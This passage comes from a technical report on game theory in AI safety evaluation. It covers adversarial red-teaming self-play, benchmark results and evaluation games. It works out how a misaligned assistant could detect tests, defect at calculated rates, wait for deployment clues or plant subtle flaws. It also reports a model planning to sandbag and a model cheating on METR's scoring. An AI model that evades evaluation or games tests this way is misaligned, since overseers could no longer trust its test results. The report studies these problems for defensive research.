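This is the minimax guarantee again. Refusing guarantees the defender 0, so a defender at equilibrium must guarantee at least 0 as well.

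The theorem doesn't show that the defender is useful. Suppose refusing is the best possible reply to at least one request. If the attacker always sends that request and the defender refuses everything, neither can gain by changing strategy, so they are in equilibrium. In practice, Liu and colleagues start half of the attacker's prompts from harmless requests, and the attacker also wins if it gets the defender to refuse one of those.

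### Safety on average and safety for every reply

The proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but language models usually sample their replies at random. Suppose the attacker always sends a request for which refusal is best, and the defender refuses, so the score is 0. The defender would respond to some other prompt with a harmful reply, scoring −1, 40% of the time and an excellent safe reply, scoring 1, the other 60%. That prompt's average score is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so the attacker has no reason to switch to it. The defender gains nothing by improving its reply to a prompt the attacker never sends. This is an equilibrium, and the other prompt is safe on average, but someone who sent it five times would have a 92% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

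Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, avoid this problem by modelling the moves as a sequence, in which the defender sees the prompt before it replies. They use subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept that requires each player's strategy to be optimal even in situations that never come up when both follow their strategies. The defender must therefore give its best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If a safe refusal is always available, unsafe replies have zero probability, because the defender would score higher by refusing. The stricter concept also excludes a defender that refuses everything, as long as the reward model scores good answers to harmless requests higher than refusals.

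The stronger conclusion needs the stronger assumption that the defender has already found the best reply to every prompt, and the attacker plays no part in the argument. Finding those replies is the hard part, because a real defender is a neural network that trains on a limited number of prompts and has to generalise to the rest. The attacker is useful because it determines which prompts the defender trains on.

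MAGIC also uses separate networks for the two roles, whereas Self-RedTeam uses one network for both. Wen and colleagues argue that a shared network receives conflicting training signals. They first use worked examples to teach the attacker how to disguise a request, since an ordinary model often refuses to do this. They then alternate between training the defender against a frozen attacker and training the attacker against a frozen defender.

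### Dropping the zero-sum assumption

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, first released in December 2025, argue that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's job too easy. If the attacker can confuse the defender into producing gibberish, the defender has failed, so in a zero-sum game the attacker has won. An attacker trained this way may learn to cause gibberish instead of looking for harmful replies. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker succeeds only if the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. With made-up scores, the payoffs for a harmful request look like this:

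| Defender's reply | Defender | Attacker in a zero-sum game | Attacker in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Safe, relevant answer | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Both players lose in the gibberish row, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the minimax guarantee no longer applies. Paulus and colleagues show that an idealised version of their game has exactly one equilibrium, but this doesn't imply that the defender is safe there. Some real attackers would be happy with gibberish, for example to put a company's customer service out of action, but AdvGame's attacker gets no reward for practising this attack.

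AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in other ways too. It uses separate networks, and its judge picks the better of two replies, because language models are better at comparing replies than at scoring them consistently. AdvGame also generates its training examples with a running average of recent versions of each model, which makes training steadier.

The change of game probably accounts for only part of AdvGame's results. Paulus and colleagues trained a variant that is close to Self-RedTeam but has separate networks and the new attacker rewards. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded against this variant 14.9% of the time, compared with 16.8% for Self-RedTeam and 4.7% for the full method. On another set, WildJailbreak, the rates were 22.3%, 41.1% and 8.5%, in the same order.

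### Results on the same small model

All three papers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The first four rows of the table show the percentage of disguised harmful requests that got a harmful reply, before and after training. The last two rows show the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

| Benchmark | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
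| HarmBench | 27.8 → 16.1 | 36.3 → 5.5 | 31.6 → 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 | 70.1 → 19.8 | 69.6 → 8.5 |
| DAN | 39.0 → 22.2 | 32.7 → 4.3 | 36.3 → 10.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3 → 17.9 | 36.5 → 2.3 | 38.6 → 1.2 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 99.2 → 97.9 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 100 → 94.4 |
| XSTest, harmless | 94.8 → 96.0 | 94.0 → 94.5 | 82.4 → 81.2 |

The columns can't be used to rank the methods because the papers used different judges and settings. Even the original model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak differs, at 86.4% in one paper and about 70% in the other two. Wen et al. and Paulus et al. each tested Self-RedTeam as well and found that their own method resisted more attacks, but neither compared MAGIC with AdvGame. All three methods also trained on plain requests from WildJailbreak, so the other benchmarks are better evidence of how well the defences generalise.

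Helpfulness fell only slightly for this model, but it fell more for some others. On Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the model then answered only 69.9% of the harmless requests, down from 98.8%. Attack success on DAN fell less, from 49.3% to 42.0%. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, MAGIC cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 58.3% to 7.6%. However, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers to ordinary questions with those of a reference model, fell from 38.1% to 31.0%. Self-RedTeam lowered Llama's win rate on the same benchmark from 24.7% to 21.4%, while the Qwen models' win rates held steady or improved.

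The benefit to the defender of an attacker that keeps learning is less clear. When Paulus and colleagues trained their attacker only to follow the required format, attack success rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak, but only from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench. In MAGIC, freezing the attacker lowered attack success on WildJailbreak from 19.8% to 12.7%, but the defender also refused more. It answered only 81.2% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 94.5% for the full method. A low attack success rate may therefore show only that a model refuses more, so evaluators need to report both attack success and how often the model answers harmless requests.

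### Where the theorem's premises fail

Liu and colleagues report that almost 100% of their defender's replies were harmless against its own attacker. But in their test of the Qwen2.5-7B version, X-Teaming, an outside attacker that can use multi-turn conversations, succeeded on 80% of requests, compared with 88% before training. A defender that satisfied the theorem's premises would have stopped all of these attacks, so at least one premise must have failed.

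One premise is that training reaches an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues say they don't guarantee. If two players of rock-paper-scissors take turns switching to their best response, they cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) proves that adversarial training can fail to settle in a similar way, even in a simple game with linear classifiers. The game has an equilibrium with a single robust classifier, but players who alternate best responses may never reach it. The result doesn't carry over directly to language models, because training changes them in small steps instead of jumping to a best response, but it shows that the existence of a safe equilibrium isn't enough reason to expect training to find it.

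Developers can check for such cycles by playing saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues did this in *GPT-Red* (2026) for an attacker trained at OpenAI and found that later versions were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. This is evidence against a cycle but not evidence of an equilibrium, because the comparison includes only attackers that this training produced.

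The theorem also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt. But in Self-RedTeam, the attacker gets only one message, which must keep the meaning of the request it starts from. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that with such restrictions, the theorem covers only attackers that obey them. It therefore doesn't cover X-Teaming's attacks, which are conversations, and this may explain much of X-Teaming's success.

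An attacker may use only a small part of the permitted set of attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. But self-play doesn't always prevent this narrowing. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker trained in alternation with a defender still settled on a few ways of framing its requests. The best defender reduced attack success from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN, whose prompts were unlike those it had trained on. The paper suggests that the narrow range of attacks may explain the weaker result on DAN. Two existing techniques for varying a model's output didn't solve the problem, because they vary the wording and not the strategy.

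The attacker's strength also affects how safe the defender becomes. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a defender against a 14-billion-parameter attacker instead of a 7-billion-parameter one, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 31.7% to 21.2%. The defender also answered fewer harmless WildJailbreak requests (88.8%, down from 95.6%), so part of the improvement may be extra caution.

The theorem's remaining premise is that the reward model is right. If the reward model scores a harmful reply as safe, the defender can give that reply at equilibrium and the theorem still holds. Wen and colleagues' figures suggest that this matters. Their defender gave harmful replies to 1.9% of plain HarmBench requests according to Qwen3Guard, the judge used to train it. In a separate HarmBench test with GPT-4o as the judge, the rate for plain requests was 13.4%. The original model's rate was about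 25% in both tests. The tests may have differed in other ways, but a defender that had learned to satisfy one particular judge would produce this pattern.

Paulus and colleagues saw a related failure when their judge scored replies one at a time instead of comparing them. Rewards looked better than usual during training, but attack success on HarmBench rose from 4.7% to 14.1%. Self-RedTeam did better when Liu and colleagues trained one version with Qwen3Guard as the judge and graded it with a different judge, WildGuard. Attack success on WildJailbreak still fell from 86.4% to 44.1%, so the gain wasn't specific to one judge, though both judges could share blind spots.

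### Testing with an attacker who moves second

A deployed model is in the position of a Stackelberg leader, so *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating AI safety as a Stackelberg security game. In such a game, a defender with limited resources commits to a plan for inspections or protection, and the attacker observes the plan before choosing a target.

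The order matters because the player who moves second can never do worse by seeing the other's choice. Write $r(A, D)$ for the average safety score when attack $A$ meets defence $D$. Then

$$\max_D \min_A r(A, D) \;\le\; \min_A \max_D r(A, D).$$

On the left, the attacker responds to the defence, and on the right, the developer responds to the attack. As in rock-paper-scissors, the two sides become equal if both players can randomise. But this doesn't help a developer who has deployed one particular defence $D_0$, which may be far from the best mixture. If $A_0$ is the set of attacks in a benchmark, then all we know is that

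$$\min_A r(A, D_0) \;\le\; r(A_0, D_0).$$

The benchmark score is an upper bound on how well the defence would do against an attacker who moves second, and its actual score against that attacker may be much lower. The gap is likely to grow if the developer trains the defence on attacks like those in the benchmark. Nasr and colleagues found that many published defences that did well against fixed attacks failed against attackers who adapted to them.

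AdvGame and MAGIC both look weaker in tests of this kind. HarmBench's prepared attacks succeeded against AdvGame's Qwen defender 4.7% of the time. Paulus and colleagues also ran three outside attackers directly against the finished defender, and these succeeded on 7.2%, 10.0% and 25.3% of requests. The third attacker uses the model's weights and doesn't produce natural language, which AdvGame was not designed to handle. Self-RedTeam was much weaker than AdvGame against the first two attackers but slightly better against the third, which succeeded on 23.4% of requests.

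Prepared attacks succeeded against MAGIC 5.5% of the time, while five outside attackers succeeded between 11% and 55% of the time, though with a different judge. Against the original model, the outside attackers succeeded between 44% and 75% of the time, so the training helped. In a test with X-Teaming, MAGIC reduced the share of individual attack prompts that worked from 50.7% to 43.0%. But the attacker could try ten strategies for each request, and at least one worked for 85.4% of requests, down from 94.9%.

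These outside attackers search for prompts that work on the finished defender, but nobody trained them specifically to beat it, so they are still not the worst case. In Go, retraining the attackers exposed weaknesses in the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested, and the same step could raise the attackers' success rates here.

### Can the defender's training partner test it?

Training an attacker alongside the defender leaves the developer with a ready-made tester. Paulus and colleagues gave theirs ten attempts at each HarmBench request and compared it with the three outside attackers:

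| Defender (Qwen2.5-7B) | AdvGame's attacker | Outside attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.6% | 45.0–61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 40.9% | 23.4–40.3% |
| AdvGame | 11.3% | 7.2–25.3% |

AdvGame's attacker is a strong test of other models, and did slightly better against Self-RedTeam than any of the outside attackers. But against the defender it trained with, it succeeded less than half as often as the best outside attacker. This is to be expected, because that defender had spent its whole training learning to resist it. Testing AdvGame's defender with this attacker alone would therefore make the defender look safer than it is.

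Training against several defenders can make an attacker less specialised. OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as emails or web pages that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. Wallace and colleagues trained it against a varied population of models because they found that an attacker trained with a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In an early experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

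GPT-Red's training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues then tested it on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest that it hadn't trained on, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red found working attacks in more scenarios than the human contestants had.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train a later model, GPT-5.6. In the same contest scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. None of the human contestants' attacks succeeded when the researchers replayed them, although the grader wrongly counted one as a success. GPT-5.6 did less well on groups of attacks, datasets and tasks that the researchers had kept out of its training, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. The researchers had picked some of these attacks for being especially strong, so GPT-5.6 would probably resist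 typical attacks more often.

All of these figures come from the company that makes both models, and the two most impressive ones are weaker evidence than they look. The contestants wrote their attacks for earlier models, so replaying them doesn't test a model against attacks adapted to it. GPT-Red is a better test because it could try attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so the defender had trained last. A stricter test would freeze GPT-5.6 and train GPT-Red further against it.

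Even then, the attacker would have the limits its developers set. GPT-Red may change only one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. This keeps it from winning in ways no real attacker could, but it also means GPT-Red can't reveal weaknesses to attacks outside those rules. Wallace and colleagues say people may find new scenarios or classes of attack GPT-Red doesn't consider. Outside testers are therefore most useful when they choose their own rules and their own judge, as well as their own prompts.

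## When the tested system responds to the test itself

A system can behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and switch to a low-emission mode until the test was over. This can also happen without anyone planning it. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers checked the replication rates of digital organisms in particular episodes to try to prevent them from replicating quickly. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others.

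### A thousand tests and ten thousand uses

Kovařík and colleagues use an evaluation game to analyse an AI company that has built a coding assistant and fears that it may plant security holes. On each input the assistant either complies, by writing secure code, or defects, by writing vulnerable code. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it does better by defecting once deployed. An aligned assistant always complies. The company runs 1,000 tests and deploys the assistant only if it sees no defection. After deployment, it uses the assistant 10,000 times.

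Suppose first that a misaligned assistant defects on each input independently with probability 1%. It then passes all 1,000 tests with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so a clean result cuts the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 to 20,000. This model is reasonable for an accidental fault, which doesn't depend on whether anyone is testing.

A misaligned assistant that recognises tests can comply in all 1,000 of them and then defect in all 10,000 uses. An aligned assistant would also pass every test, so if the company starts with a 50% estimate of misalignment, a clean result leaves it at 50%, and running ten times as many tests wouldn't change it. The tests can still show what the assistant is able to do, because it can't demonstrate a skill it lacks, although a failure may only mean that it hid the skill.

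### A system that cannot tell tests from deployment

Suppose that the tests look exactly like real use and the deployed assistant doesn't remember taking them. It then can't tell the first test from the last real task. The assistant has imperfect recall, which means that it can forget information it once had (*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, 2026). This would be a strange assumption about a person, but a developer can start every copy of a program from the same saved state.

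All the tests and uses then lie in one information set, so the assistant has to defect with the same probability $p$ on every input. It earns nothing if the company rejects it. Once deployed, it earns 1 each time it defects and $u$ each time it complies. With $N$ tests, its expected payoff per planned use is

$$(1-p)^N\,[\,p + (1-p)u\,].$$

The first factor is the chance of passing, and the second is the average payoff per use after that. To find the best $p$, write $q = 1-p$, which turns the expression into $q^N - (1-u)q^{N+1}$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $N q^{N-1} = (N+1)(1-u)q^N$, and so

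$$p = 1 - \frac{N}{(N+1)(1-u)}.$$

If the assistant gains nothing from complying, $u = 0$ and $p = 1/(N+1)$, or one defection in 1,001 inputs. It passes with probability $(1000/1001)^{1000}$, which is about 37%, and then defects about ten times in 10,000 uses. After a clean result, the chance that the assistant is misaligned is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.37}{0.5 \times 0.37 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 27\%.$$

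The assistant must randomise here to earn more than 0. If it always complies, it earns 0, and if it always defects, it never reaches deployment and also earns 0. The best mixture earns about 3.7. In a game with perfect recall, a player facing a fixed opponent always has a best response that involves no randomness, but with imperfect recall it may not. The assistant could randomise without generating random numbers, by defecting only on some kind of input that comes up about once in 1,001.

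When $u = 0$, extra tests hardly change the chance of passing, which levels off at $1/e$, or about 37%, but they do make the assistant defect less often. With 100,000 tests, it would defect about once in 100,000 inputs, so the company would expect 0.1 defections in its 10,000 uses.

These predictions are extremely sensitive to $u$:

| Payoff from complying, $u$ | Defection rate | Chance of passing | Chance of misalignment after passing | Defections in 10,000 uses |
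|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.1% | 0.002% | 0.002% | 109 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 |

Once $u$ exceeds $1/(N+1)$, here about 0.001, the formula gives a negative $p$, so the best choice is never to defect, because deployment is worth too much to risk. The tests can't show whether such an assistant is misaligned, but it does no harm as long as it can't tell testing from deployment. An evaluator would need to know $u$ to within about a hundredth to say which row of the table applies.

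### Screening, discipline and memory

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, proved the results behind this example. They concentrate on the case where $u$ is negative, meaning that a misaligned system does worse by complying in deployment than by never being deployed. If it gains $R$ from defecting and loses 1 from complying, its best compliance rate against a company that rejects any defection is

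$$\frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}.$$

This stays below $R/(R+1)$ no matter how many tests there are, so with enough tests the company catches almost every misaligned system. Chen and colleagues call this screening. They also describe a disciplining effect, in which a misaligned system that passes the tests still complies some of the time.

A company that can commit to a rule in advance may do better by tolerating some failures. Suppose that $R = 9$, and that the company gains 1 from each good action and loses 1 from each bad one. It announces that it will deploy any system whose compliance rate over a large number of tests meets a threshold slightly below 90%. A misaligned system then does best by complying just often enough to pass. The company earns about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per use from that system, compared with 0 from rejecting it.

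This arrangement fails without a binding commitment. If the company profits even from misaligned systems, it will deploy them whatever the tests show, so those systems have no reason to comply. In equilibrium, the company can do no better than if it identified and rejected every misaligned system.

Whether the system forgets its earlier tasks also matters. Chen and colleagues consider a system that remembers them all but doesn't know how many tests the company will run. The company can still screen or discipline the system if it can commit to a random number of tests, but otherwise the tests are worthless. Suppose the company can't commit and never runs more than 1,000 tests. A misaligned system that remembers 1,000 tasks knows the next is real, and defects. A company that was too suspicious to deploy without testing therefore won't deploy at that point. The 1,000th task then becomes the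 last one that could be real, so the same argument applies to it, and so on back to the first.

These results assume that the system follows the plan that looks best before the game starts. Players with imperfect recall can have reasons to change their plans midway, depending on how they estimate where they are in the game.

### Occasional clues

Suppose that a fraction $d$ of real uses contain a sign that never appears in a test, such as a reply from a live service that the company can't imitate. The assistant can safely defect whenever it sees the sign. If it defects with probability $p$ on all other inputs, and $u = 0$, its expected payoff per planned use is

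$$(1-p)^N\,[\,d + (1-d)p\,].$$

Raising $p$ slightly above zero gains the assistant $1-d$ per unit of $p$ but loses it $Nd$, because it may now fail a test and never get to use the sign. The best $p$ is therefore zero whenever $d$ is at least $1/(N+1)$. With 1,000 tests, this holds if at least one real use in 1,001 contains the sign. If 1% of real uses contain it, a misaligned assistant passes every test and then defects about 100 times. Running more tests doesn't help, because it gives the assistant more reason to wait for the sign.

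The company is better off if every clue also sometimes appears in tests. Chen and colleagues prove that, in that case, enough tests will catch almost every misaligned system with negative $u$, even if the clues are usually accurate. This suggests that evaluators should include convincing signs of deployment in some of their tests.

A giveaway that appears only in tests can let the assistant defect more often in deployment without lowering its chance of passing. Suppose 99% of the 1,000 tests contain a giveaway and real uses never do, again with $u = 0$. The assistant complies whenever it sees the giveaway, so only about ten tests can catch it defecting. Its best choice is to defect on about 10% of the inputs without a giveaway. It still passes 37% of the time, but it defects about 1,000 times in deployment instead of ten.

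### Harm that the evaluator cannot see

In the model so far, the company notices every defection. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, "pretend", in which a misaligned assistant advances its own aims as far as it can without any risk of detection. In the coding example, it might write code with a flaw too subtle for the company's reviewers to spot. Pretending serves the assistant's aims better than complying and looks the same to the company, so a misaligned assistant never complies.

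The earlier formula still applies if we replace $u$ with the payoff from pretending. If a subtle flaw is worth 5% as much as an obvious one, that payoff is 0.05, far above the threshold of 0.001. The assistant therefore pretends on every input, passes every test and puts subtle flaws into all 10,000 programs. More tests of the same kind lower the threshold further, but better reviewers could remove the option of pretending.

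Honest mistakes also make the test less informative. If an aligned assistant accidentally writes vulnerable code once in 1,001 inputs, it passes only 37% of the time, the same rate as the misaligned assistant with $u = 0$. A clean result then leaves the chance of misalignment at 50%.

### Paying to simulate another player

Evaluators can test a copy of a system to predict what the deployed copy will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate another before choosing a move.

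Suppose that a company and a system each earn 1 if the company deploys the system and it complies. If the system defects after deployment, the company loses 2 and the system earns 2. Both earn 0 without deployment. If the company can't predict the system's choice, the system would defect, so the company doesn't deploy it. Now suppose the company can pay 0.1 to simulate the system and learn its choice in advance. In one equilibrium, the company runs the simulation half the time and otherwise deploys without checking, while the system defects 5% of the time. The company averages 0.85 and the system averages 1, so both do better than they would without simulation. The system still defects sometimes because the company would have no reason to pay for the simulation if it never did.

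Cheap simulation can also hurt both players. In one of the paper's examples, two players could profit from working together, but the first player's money is protected by a password. If the second player can cheaply simulate the first player's choice of password, the second will steal the money. The first player expects this and refuses to collaborate, so both would be better off if simulation were expensive.

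A simulation in these games reveals the choice the other player will make. A safety test is less informative because it shows only what one copy did on one occasion. A system that defects at random may comply in the test and defect the next time.

### Do current models recognise tests?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 language models records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked which were tests. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored best.

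The scores depend partly on how the researchers collected the conversations. Every model tended to judge those written by Claude models as more like real use, so a different mix could change the ranking. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on how much models notice unprompted, if the models answer honestly.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found a much sharper difference. GPT-5.2 labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records in each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions, seemed to drive most of its judgements.

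These figures are close to the example in which 99% of tests contain a giveaway. If a misaligned assistant with $u = 0$ could use GPT-5.2's labels in that game, the false alarms on real conversations would reduce its defections only from about 1,000 to about 950. This probably overstates the danger from GPT-5.2 itself, because the researchers asked it directly and gave it the complete record. The reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote as it worked explicitly mentioned an evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, depending on the group, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

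A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce Claude 3.7's reasoning from a test whose documentation stated that a high biology score would prevent deployment. The model planned to give some wrong answers, but then decided that this was probably a test of ethics and gave the correct ones.

In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose prompt said they were deployed still indicated 15% to 55% of the time that they were in an evaluation. Some misbehaviour in tests may therefore come from models that don't believe the scenario, which makes it weaker evidence that a model plans to deceive evaluators.

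A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less if it is equally common in real use. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If users set the same odd-looking tasks as the evaluators, the model will be just as suspicious in deployment, and the test may still predict its behaviour.

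### Playing to the scorer

A system can also exploit how a test is scored. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

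| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for exploits that may not work outside the test. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

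The scorer's rules set the payoffs, and cheating can be a best response to them. But METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so the same model might cheat less under clearer rules.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was open, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who sees only the number of detected defections can't tell whether a model has stopped defecting or learned to hide it.

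### Will realistic tests be enough?

Kovařík and colleagues warn against confusing results about their model with results about the world. When the system can't distinguish tests from deployment, the model suggests that a company can make the harm as small as it likes by running more tests. This conclusion fails if the system is sometimes certain that it is in deployment, or if it can do harm that the company doesn't notice. It also depends on whether systems have the stable goals that the model assumes.

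More capable AI should help evaluators write realistic tests, but it should also be better at spotting unrealistic ones, and nobody yet knows which effect will be stronger. Some people think developers will always be able to make tests that a system can't tell from real use, which Kovařík and colleagues regard as speculation about how future methods will work on future systems.

Recent work gives some grounds for optimism about making tests realistic. Williams and colleagues built tests from real ChatGPT conversations by removing the last reply and having a new model write a replacement. With GPT-5.2, three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. When the rate of some misbehaviour later changed by at least half, these tests had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute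 and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that artificial scenarios became more convincing when a copy of the tested model criticised them and suggested improvements.

Tests built from past conversations still miss rare failures. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. The method can also be badly wrong about more common problems. It predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest prediction errors to differences between the test environment and the real one.

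Tasks that involve tools are harder to imitate, because the tools' replies depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools in coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees' work, then showed a GPT-5.4-based judge one real and one simulated continuation of each task. When GPT-5.4 had little outside information for the simulation, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when GPT-5.4 had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only network services. As with a failed search for an exploiter, this shows only that one judge couldn't find a difference, and a more capable system might.

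## How far AI systems can be treated as rational players

The evaluation game in the previous section predicts that a misaligned assistant will follow its best strategy. That prediction can fail if the assistant doesn't choose rationally. By contrast, measuring how much an exploiter wins from a poker program doesn't require assuming that the program plays rationally.

### What an equilibrium prediction assumes

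To predict a language model's behaviour from the equilibrium of a game, we have to assume that:

1. The model has stable preferences, so it ranks the same outcomes in the same order however the prompt describes them.
2. Those preferences match the stated payoffs. A model that also cares about its partner's points is playing a different game from the one in the table.
3. Its beliefs fit together and fit what the other players actually do.
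4. It finds the best action, given its preferences and beliefs, and takes it.
5. It expects the other players to be rational in the same way, and it is right.

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so we can predict that a rational player will defect without assuming anything about what it expects the partner to do. But if a model cooperates, we can't tell from that move alone whether it values its partner's points, misread the payoffs or expected another round.

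Most of the methods in this report require much less of the tested system:

| Method | What it requires of the tested system |
|---|---|
| Average scores and Elo ratings | Behaviour that stays the same after the test |
| Exploitability | A strategy that stays fixed while the exploiter searches |
| Nash averaging and deviation ratings | Fixed behaviour, since the "players" are imaginary people choosing between systems |
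| Safe-equilibrium theorems in red teaming | Training that has actually reached an equilibrium |
| Evaluation games | Known preferences, and behaviour as if the system optimised |
| Equilibrium predictions of behaviour | All five assumptions above |

Measuring an AI system's exploitability does not require assuming that the system has preferences or beliefs, because the exploiter does all the optimising and the payoffs only have to describe what the evaluator cares about.

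### Players who make mistakes

Quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, drops the assumption that players always find the best action. Players choose better actions more often, but not always. In the usual "logit" version, player $i$ chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\sigma_i(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i(a,\,\sigma_{-i})}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda U_i(a',\,\sigma_{-i})}},$$

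where $U_i(a, \sigma_{-i})$ is the action's expected payoff given how the others play, and $\lambda$ measures how sharply the player responds to payoffs. Suppose one action earns 3 points and another earns 2. With $\lambda = 0$, the player ignores payoffs and picks each half the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the player picks the better action with probability $e^3/(e^3 + e^2)$, or 73%, and with $\lambda = 3$ this rises to 95%.

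It is an equilibrium because each player responds to the mistakes the other actually makes. Take the earlier version of matching pennies, in which the matcher wins 4 points if both coins show heads and 1 if both show tails, while the other player wins 1 if they differ. Solving the two players' equations together gives:

| $\lambda$ | Matcher plays heads | Other player plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
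| 1 | 72% | 39% |
| 5 | 63% | 22% |
| 20 | 53% | 20% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 20% |

Unlike a Nash equilibrium player, a quantal response player favors the action that could win her the larger prize, as people and language models did in the experiments described earlier. The table also shows that a matcher who plays heads half the time could be perfectly rational or completely random. To tell which, an evaluator would have to look at play in the other role or in another game.

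### Why the rationality parameter depends on units

The $\lambda$ estimated from a model's choices depends on the units of the payoffs, which makes it a poor rationality score on its own. $\lambda$ appears in the formula only when multiplied by a payoff, so multiplying every payoff by $s$ divides the fitted $\lambda$ by $s$. For example, a player who picks an action worth 3 dollars over one worth 2 dollars 73% of the time has a $\lambda$ of 1. If we write the payoffs as 300 and 200 cents, the same choices give a $\lambda$ of 0.01.

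Multiplying $\lambda$ by the typical gap between the best and worst payoffs removes the units. Pechon-Elkins and Chun do this in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), but they point out another problem. Language models choose words at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a single word decides the move, halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. The player who picked the better action 73% of the time would pick it 88% of the time, with no change in what the model has learned about the game.

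### Counting steps of reasoning

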